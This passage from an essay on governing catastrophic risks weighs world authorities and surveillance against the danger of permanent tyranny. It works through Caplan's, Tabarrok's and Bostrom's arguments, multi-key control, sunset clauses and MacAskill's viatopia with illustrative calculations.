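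The Reagan administration supported the ozone treaty even though most of the benefits would come long after it left office. The low cost, satellite images of the ozone hole and the public's existing fear of cancer made this easier. Governments may find it harder to keep paying once a danger seems to be under control. The smaller sum for the Multilateral Fund in 2026 is consistent with this, though national budgets were also under pressure.

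Regulated firms can also capture the institutions that are supposed to control them. A rule may cost one company billions while saving each citizen a few dollars, so the company has much more reason than any citizen to hire lobbyists and experts. Regulators often depend on the same firms for technical information, and in AI, the company that had an incident supplies most of the content of the incident report.

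The chemical industry used its influence to oppose stricter rules on CFCs for about a decade. Governments were still susceptible to lobbying when the Montreal Protocol was agreed, and it succeeded partly because DuPont's interests had changed. Makers of synthetic DNA might likewise welcome compulsory screening if it applied to all their competitors. An AI company is less likely to welcome a limit on its most capable models, since it has no safer product that would earn as much.

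The last obstacle is the Collingridge dilemma from the first section, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Better forecasting alone would not remove this obstacle, because it comes partly from ignorance and partly from entrenchment.

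CFCs closely fit the first half of the dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is new. Their inventors chose them for safety, and more than forty years passed before anyone identified the threat to ozone. By then CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics factories. Governments still removed them within a few decades, because the substitutes worked in much the same equipment or needed only moderate changes. Late control was practical, and it came in time for the ozone layer to begin recovering once emissions fell. With an engineered pathogen, governments might not get the chance to try again if their first attempt at control failed.

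Even the Montreal Protocol's remedy caused unforeseen harm, as HFCs turned out to warm the climate and leaks from feedstocks proved much larger than expected. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can easily correct. The protocol's members can tighten many limits by a vote, whereas a single government can block a change to the biological weapons rules. Among the new AI laws, the EU's comes closest to the protocol in this respect, because the Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk without new legislation.

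## Preventing catastrophe without permanent entrenchment

Most of the institutions that guard against catastrophe are too weak to stop a determined state or a careful terrorist. Making them much stronger might produce a government that nobody could ever remove. The dilemma has three premises:

1. Only close monitoring and worldwide enforcement can prevent some catastrophes.
2. An authority with those powers makes permanent tyranny more likely.
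3. Permanent tyranny may be as bad as the catastrophe.

Even if all three are true, governments may still be right to accept such powers, because a large fall in the risk of catastrophe could justify a small increase in the risk of tyranny.

### Whether prevention needs so much power

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the main argument for the first premise. In an essay on the case for tyranny, the philosopher Huemer (2020) gives a reason to take even tiny risks seriously. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, about 100 trillion people have yet to live. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would laugh at anyone who worried about it.

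The same arithmetic applies to tyranny. A one-in-a-million chance that a world government oppresses all 100 trillion people is equivalent, in expectation, to the oppression of 100 million people. The number of future people therefore makes both risks important, but it does not determine which is larger.

Maxwell Tabarrok disputes the first premise in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, where he defends political liberty and technological progress. He argues that surveillance is only one of many possible protections, and that cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or a stronger immune system could also defeat a bioterrorist. He calls such inventions antidotes, and thinks a free society finds them sooner because many people search at once.

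His argument can be illustrated with Bostrom's urn. In this example, the urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. Civilisation survives only if the antidote comes out before the black ball or with it. The chance of survival is 50 per cent if people draw one ball at a time, 56 per cent if they draw random batches of two, and 72 per cent if they draw batches of five, because larger batches are more likely to contain both balls.

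This result assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote, and that the antidote works as soon as somebody invents it. Tabarrok thinks antidotes must be plentiful because harmless inventions vastly outnumber disastrous ones. But their number does not guarantee that any of them counters a particular weapon. Factories also need months to make a vaccine for billions of people, while a pathogen spreads by itself.

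The first premise is most plausible for weapons that individuals could make from common materials before anyone has a defence, and for conflicts in which powerful states gain by attacking first or refusing to cooperate. It is false for many other dangers. For example, governments phased out CFCs without watching private citizens.

### Caplan's fear of world government

Bryan Caplan gives the best-known argument for the second premise in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He considers whether twentieth-century totalitarian states were inherently short-lived or just unlucky. If they were unlucky, a future regime could learn from their mistakes.

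In a draft he quoted on Econlib (2005), Caplan says a totalitarian state lasts only if it solves the problem of succession. The safest method would be to shield future leaders from foreign ideas. But a state with freer and richer rivals would then fall behind them, so it has to let some of its ablest people see how others live, and some of those people stop believing in the system.

A world government would have no such rivals. It could isolate its future leaders without falling behind anyone, its subjects would have no better-run country to compare it with or flee to, and no foreign army could overthrow it. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and any technology that solves the succession problem the main technological danger.

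North Korea is partial evidence against the view that outside rivals reliably bring down totalitarian states. The Kim family has ruled for more than seventy years beside a much richer and freer neighbour. However, isolation has left the country severely poor, a problem that a world government would not face in the same way.

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. In his chapter, he lowers the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if it falls to one.

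80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the risk over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. The two estimates are closer than they look, since 5 per cent over ten centuries is about 0.5 per cent per century. They cover slightly different risks, because 80,000 Hours is concerned with regimes that last many millennia or for ever. Its figure is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist a would-be permanent dictator, but under a world government there might be no independent countries left to do so.

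Caplan also worries that exaggerated fears of disaster could become the excuse for world government. He thinks people underrate moderation and inaction. Many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich gradually, while some that waged total war on it starved. The comparison is less reassuring for an engineered pathogen, because a government that waits may not get another chance to stop it.

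A tyranny might also be worse at preventing disasters. A review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the collection that contains Caplan's chapter, highlights the claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, though in some ways better equipped to handle the ones they take seriously. Advisers in such a regime might well keep quiet about dangers their rulers don't want to hear about.

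### Arguments over a world authority

World government could do a lot of good besides preventing catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that it could end wars between states, cut military spending, promote trade and perhaps send more help to the poor. He adds that better surveillance could reduce crime, and with it the need for harsh punishments.

A commenter on Caplan's Econlib post argued that a carefully planned world federation would be safer than an empire that grew by accident. Would-be despots usually claim extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and a world government would not have one. Another commenter replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to go. A despot without foreign enemies can also invent domestic ones.

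Some objections apply even to a well-meaning world government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people could not escape bad policies by moving abroad. It also argues that voters would know even less about a world government than about their national governments, because someone with one vote among billions would have little reason to study the issues. Bostrom himself warns that a world government could be a single point of failure. If one ideology or interest group captured it, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

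Tabarrok argues that a state powerful enough to prevent catastrophe might not do so. National governments could already tax carbon and traffic congestion, but many subsidise fossil fuels and driving instead. A world state would also first have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might enrich its rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. In his view, an AI system that watched everyone and could send armed police after them would itself be a serious danger.

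A reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replied that Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's proposal, since Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and gives no overall verdict. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, but it does not answer Tabarrok's worry about incentives. Tabarrok does not reject all global governance. He accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderately increasing such controls could be worthwhile.

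Bostrom argues that some extra risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting" to protect civilisation from easily made weapons. He also suggests that a well-designed surveillance project could lower the risk of totalitarianism. If governments built nothing in advance, a terrible attack might frighten them into hastily building something much worse.

In an invented example, a surveillance system designed in calm conditions carries a 4 per cent risk of tyranny, and a rushed one carries a 20 per cent risk. If the chance of an attack that triggers the rushed version is 30 per cent, waiting carries a 6 per cent risk and building early is safer, but if the chance is only 10 per cent, the risk from waiting falls to 2 per cent and waiting is safer. The case for building early also depends on the careful system surviving the panic after an attack, when a frightened government might keep the cameras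 and remove the safeguards.

### How bad permanent tyranny would be

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population. 80,000 Hours argues that a regime of this kind that never ended could be as bad as extinction, or worse. *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) gives one reason to think it could be worse: the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure.

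But a permanent tyranny need not be as cruel as the Khmer Rouge. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and a government with no fear of losing power might have little reason to use terror. If most of its subjects found their lives worth living, many people would prefer it to extinction.

The comparison also depends on how severe the catastrophe is. Civilisation could recover from an event that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation, while a tyranny that lasted a million years could harm vastly more people. The third premise is therefore easier to defend when the alternative is a terrible pandemic than when it is human extinction.

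### Comparing the two risks

Suppose that without a world authority, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of permanent tyranny is 1 per cent, and that an authority would cut the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority does net harm if it raises the chance of tyranny above 7 per cent, because that increase is larger than the six-point cut in the chance of catastrophe. If tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, the limit is 13 per cent.

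In general, the highest acceptable chance of tyranny is *t* + (*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*v*, where *t* is the initial chance of tyranny, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the chances of catastrophe without and with the authority, and *v* is how bad tyranny is relative to catastrophe. The table shows this limit for several cases, all with *t* at 1 per cent.

| How bad tyranny is relative to catastrophe | Catastrophe risk falls from 10% to 4% | From 1% to 0.4% | From 0.1% to 0.04% |
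|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 4% | 1.3% | 1.03% |
| Equally bad | 7% | 1.6% | 1.06% |
| Half as bad | 13% | 2.2% | 1.12% |
| A tenth as bad | 61% | 7% | 1.6% |

The calculation treats the two outcomes as mutually exclusive and leaves out everything else an authority might do, such as preventing ordinary wars or restricting freedom for a few decades.

Nobody knows the real numbers. There has never been a world government, so there is no record of how often one becomes a tyranny. The chance of catastrophe depends partly on weapons that have not been invented yet. Even with perfect forecasts, people would disagree about *v*, because it is a moral judgement.

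Rough estimates can still settle some cases. Suppose an authority would cut the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points and raise the risk of tyranny by half a point, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Its supporters would be right to want it even if they had underestimated the added risk of tyranny tenfold. If it cut the risk of catastrophe by only 0.06 points, it would do far more harm than good.

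Caplan's estimates imply that world government raises the risk of a thousand-year tyranny from 5 to 25 per cent. Someone who accepts them should support world government only if it would reduce the risk of an equally bad catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points over the same thousand years. That threshold is high but not absurd, given that Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six for this century alone.

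How long an authority lasts also matters. It might reduce the risk of catastrophe by six points during one dangerous century, then stay in place and add half a point of tyranny risk every century. After a little over twelve centuries, the accumulated risk of tyranny would cancel the reduction. An authority that disbanded when the danger passed would avoid most of that added risk.

### Who decides which risk to take

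Two people who agree on every probability in the table could still reach opposite conclusions if they chose different values of *v*, so whoever chooses *v* largely makes the decision for everyone else.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that existing methods of studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. The challenges it identifies include people's differing values and the dangers of taking exceptional measures to prevent catastrophe. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach measures existential risk by the loss of future value, using utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist assumptions (transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits). Most people do not share these assumptions, and Cremer and Kemp think the approach suits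 the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) makes the related complaint that MacAskill presumes to act as humanity's partial legislator without anyone's consent. Drawing on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, he holds that being forced to take part in ends one finds repugnant is very bad. People who strongly share this view would give tyranny a high value of *v*, even if the tyrant kept everyone comfortable.

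A vote cannot establish how likely a pathogen is to escape, and voters often neglect rare dangers. Future people, who have the most at stake, cannot vote. But wider participation can add knowledge that a small circle of researchers lacks. People who have lived under a secret police, for instance, know how neighbours come to inform on one another. Experts could publish ranges for the probabilities and leave elected bodies to decide which losses are tolerable. Both would need to do this before an emergency, while there is still time to argue.

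### Watching materials instead of people

Controls on a few dangerous materials reduce the conflict between preventing catastrophe and avoiding permanent entrenchment, because inspectors learn little about anyone's private life. An official who weighs plutonium does not find out who attended a political meeting. If a tyrant captured the inspectorate, he could deny equipment to disloyal regions, but he would not gain a list of his opponents.

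Such controls work only while the dangerous ingredient is scarce, and they may restrain the wrong people. Tabarrok gives the example of an international ban on enriching uranium with lasers. General Electric and Hitachi, which might use the method for nuclear power, would probably obey, but North Korea probably would not. The ban would slow peaceful uses more than military ones. This is a reason to pair any ban with inspections that can detect cheating.

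### Monitoring that reveals only violations

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which a monitoring system gives each official only the information they legitimately need. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) works out an example in which an inspector wants to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but the owner refuses to reveal the design.

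The inspector first chooses a warhead from a deployed missile as a reference, since a country is unlikely to deploy fakes. Before the test, the owner secretly loads a set of detectors with starting counts, chosen so that a real warhead will bring every detector to the same total. The owner then beams neutrons through each object onto the detectors.

Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 800 at another, and the agreed total is 1,000. The owner loads the detectors at those points with starting counts of 700 and 200. Both detectors finish at 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets 500 neutrons through at the first point would produce 1,200 there. The owner could try to load different counts for a fake, but the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, so the inspector would probably catch the trick.

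Similar methods can protect the privacy of people who buy synthetic DNA. The SecureDNA Foundation offers software that compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, so the screening service does not see what an honest customer has ordered.

This kind of monitoring requires a precise definition of the violation in advance, and a government could change that definition. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photos on its customers' phones with a list of known child abuse images. Critics warned that governments would demand that Apple add political images to the list, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. A list of pathogens is harder to abuse, because no genetic sequence identifies a dissident. Plots have no comparable signature, so software for detecting them has to analyse conversations and behaviour, as in Bostrom's scheme for watching everyone. A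 government could use the same software to detect dissent.

### Dividing control over enforcement

Bostrom also proposes that a surveillance system should operate only with the permission of several independent parties. Suppose five bodies each hold a key. Each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant's control and approves a justified action 95 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Chance that a tyrant can use the system | Chance that a justified action goes ahead |
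|---|---|---|
| One body with sole control | 10% | 95% |
| Any one of five keys | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 98% |
| All five | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring three of the five keys protects against tyranny better than sole control does, and it blocks fewer justified actions. Requiring all five gives the best protection against tyranny but blocks almost a quarter of justified actions.

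These results depend on the five bodies being independent. A party that captures a legislature can often appoint the judges and regulators too, so five departments of one government may amount to a single key. Separate countries are more independent, but each would be tempted to withhold its key to protect itself or an ally, much as the permanent members of the UN Security Council use their vetoes. The keys also restrain nobody if the police or machines that carry out orders will act without the keys.

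### Slower adoption when harm is irreversible

Governments could also reduce some risks by delaying a technology while people learn about it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this option in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes each sector that adopts it more productive but might cause a disaster. The longer society goes without a disaster, the safer the technology appears. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot return to the old one.

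A much simpler example with invented numbers shows why this irreversibility favours delay. A new technology will bring total benefits of 100 if it is safe, including 10 in the first year. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case anyone who has adopted it loses 150.

- **Adopting now:** 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75.
- **Waiting a year to learn whether it is safe:** 0.9 × 90 = 81.

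Waiting is better, even though the technology is probably safe. If adopters could switch back after losing only 10, adopting now would be worth 89, and the delay would be a mistake.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in the technology's productivity can justify slower adoption, if the damage is large and grows with productivity. If the first-year benefit in the simple example stays at 10 while the total benefit doubles to 200 and the possible loss doubles to 300, adopting now is worth 150 and waiting is worth 171. The advantage of waiting rises from 6 to 21 because waiting gives up the same first-year benefit as before but avoids twice the possible loss.

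In the model, companies adopt new technology too quickly because they do not bear all the damage it causes. A uniform tax helps but is usually not enough, because the danger differs between sectors. A regulator might allow a new AI system in advertising long before allowing it to run a power grid.

Taxes and licences of this kind require much less power than constant surveillance. But they work only if a government can control adoption, and a country that delays alone may lose ground to others. They also do little about a published recipe for a pathogen, because a single user can cause the disaster.

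The same reasoning applies to surveillance. A government that installs a monitoring system it may never be able to remove is taking an irreversible step under uncertainty, so it has a reason to begin with small trials. But Bostrom's point about timing also applies, since a new weapon might appear before the trials are finished. How long a government can safely wait therefore depends on how much warning it expects.

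### Powers that expire

In Forethought's collection *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep humanity's options open. A sunset clause, for example, makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The law's supporters must then win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it.

The record of emergency powers is mixed:

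| Measure | When it was due to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, 1974 | After six months | Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for more than 25 years, then passed a permanent law |
| US national emergency over Iran, 1979 | Every year, unless the president renews it | Every president since has renewed it |
| US Patriot Act, 2001 (16 surveillance provisions) | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions |
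| French state of emergency, 2015 | After 12 days | Parliament extended it six times, then put similar powers into ordinary law in 2017 |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | After two years | Most of the temporary powers expired on time or earlier |

These are prominent cases, so they do not show how often sunset clauses succeed, but they suggest a reason for the difference. Pandemic restrictions burdened almost everyone, and people could see the danger receding. Surveillance of suspected terrorists bothers few voters, and no government can announce that terrorism is over. An authority set up to stop engineered pathogens would more closely resemble the terrorism laws. A sunset clause may even help an excessive law pass, because doubtful legislators expect another chance to reject it.

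The Roman Republic had more success for some three centuries. It appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months, and they gave up the office as required. The limit failed when generals commanded armies loyal to them personally. Sulla took the dictatorship without a time limit in 82 BC, though he later resigned, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC.

Making emergency powers progressively harder to renew might work better than setting a simple deadline. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that a state of emergency should need support from 60 per cent of legislators after its first two months, then 70 per cent, then 80. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60 per cent.

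Any rule that requires an authority to win a vote at each renewal assumes that the authority cannot control the vote. An authority that used its powers to make defeat much less likely at each renewal might never lose, as in MacAskill's concept of lock-in escape velocity.

A technical deadline could help prevent entrenchment. Several countries might each hold part of a code that the enforcement machines needed every year, so the machines would stop working unless enough of those countries renewed it. A captured legislature could not keep the system running alone. However, a quarrel between those countries could leave the world unprotected at a dangerous moment.

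### The long reflection and viatopia

If people made the world safe for a time, they would still have to decide what to do with the future. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then spends as long as it needs on the long reflection, the debate described in the third section, and only afterwards tries to bring about the future it has chosen. Most people could carry on with ordinary lives during the reflection.

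MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal called viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, "whatever they may be". He suggests that existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. The long reflection is one version of viatopia. MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake today to commit to a particular ideal, as a utopia does, because people know so little about what the best futures would look like.

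MacAskill gives an example in which we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the future if we survive would be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would increase expected value by 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would increase it by 72 per cent. An authority that guaranteed survival but lowered the quality of the future from 10 to 8 per cent would leave expected value unchanged. These figures are close to MacAskill's own views. Someone who thinks that a free and comfortable world would be nearly ideal should give survival much more weight.

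Somebody must guard the process by stopping a state from conquering its neighbours, a company from claiming distant stars, and a movement from fixing its children's beliefs for ever. These guardians would need to detect such plans and have the power to prevent them, which brings back the original dilemma. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must first lock in some institutions and ideas, including tolerance, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu discuss this paradox and point out that a tolerant society may let in movements that intend to abolish tolerance.

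Guardians who excluded those movements would be judging which moral views were acceptable. Schliesser says that real moral pluralism has to include closed-minded people who have no wish to explore new values. A religious community that believes God settled ethics long ago might see several centuries of official open-mindedness as rule by a rival creed.

Persson and Savulescu also doubt that impartial concern for future people will ever become the world's leading ideal, because people favour themselves, those close to them and the near future. They add that harming is easier than helping, since anyone with a car could kill many people in a crowd on any day, but almost nobody could save as many. A terrible future could therefore result from mistakes and side effects, even if nobody wanted it. This is an objection to MacAskill's hope that the future will go well because people sometimes pursue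 good for its own sake but rarely pursue evil that way.

One proposed remedy is moral enhancement, including biological changes that make people less partial. This might make a long reflection more likely to succeed, but its designers would be choosing the values of later generations before the reflection had begun.

A good outcome may not require everyone to be impartial. In Forethought's collection, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether compromise between people with the right moral view and everyone else could be enough. People who care mostly about their own families and countries might, for example, give up distant galaxies in return for more resources near home. But a group that could take what it wanted would have no reason to bargain, so the balance of power would have to last as long as the debate. The participants would also have to agree on when to end the debate. A fixed deadline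 might arrive before they had settled anything, and without one the guardians could always claim that humanity needed more time to think.
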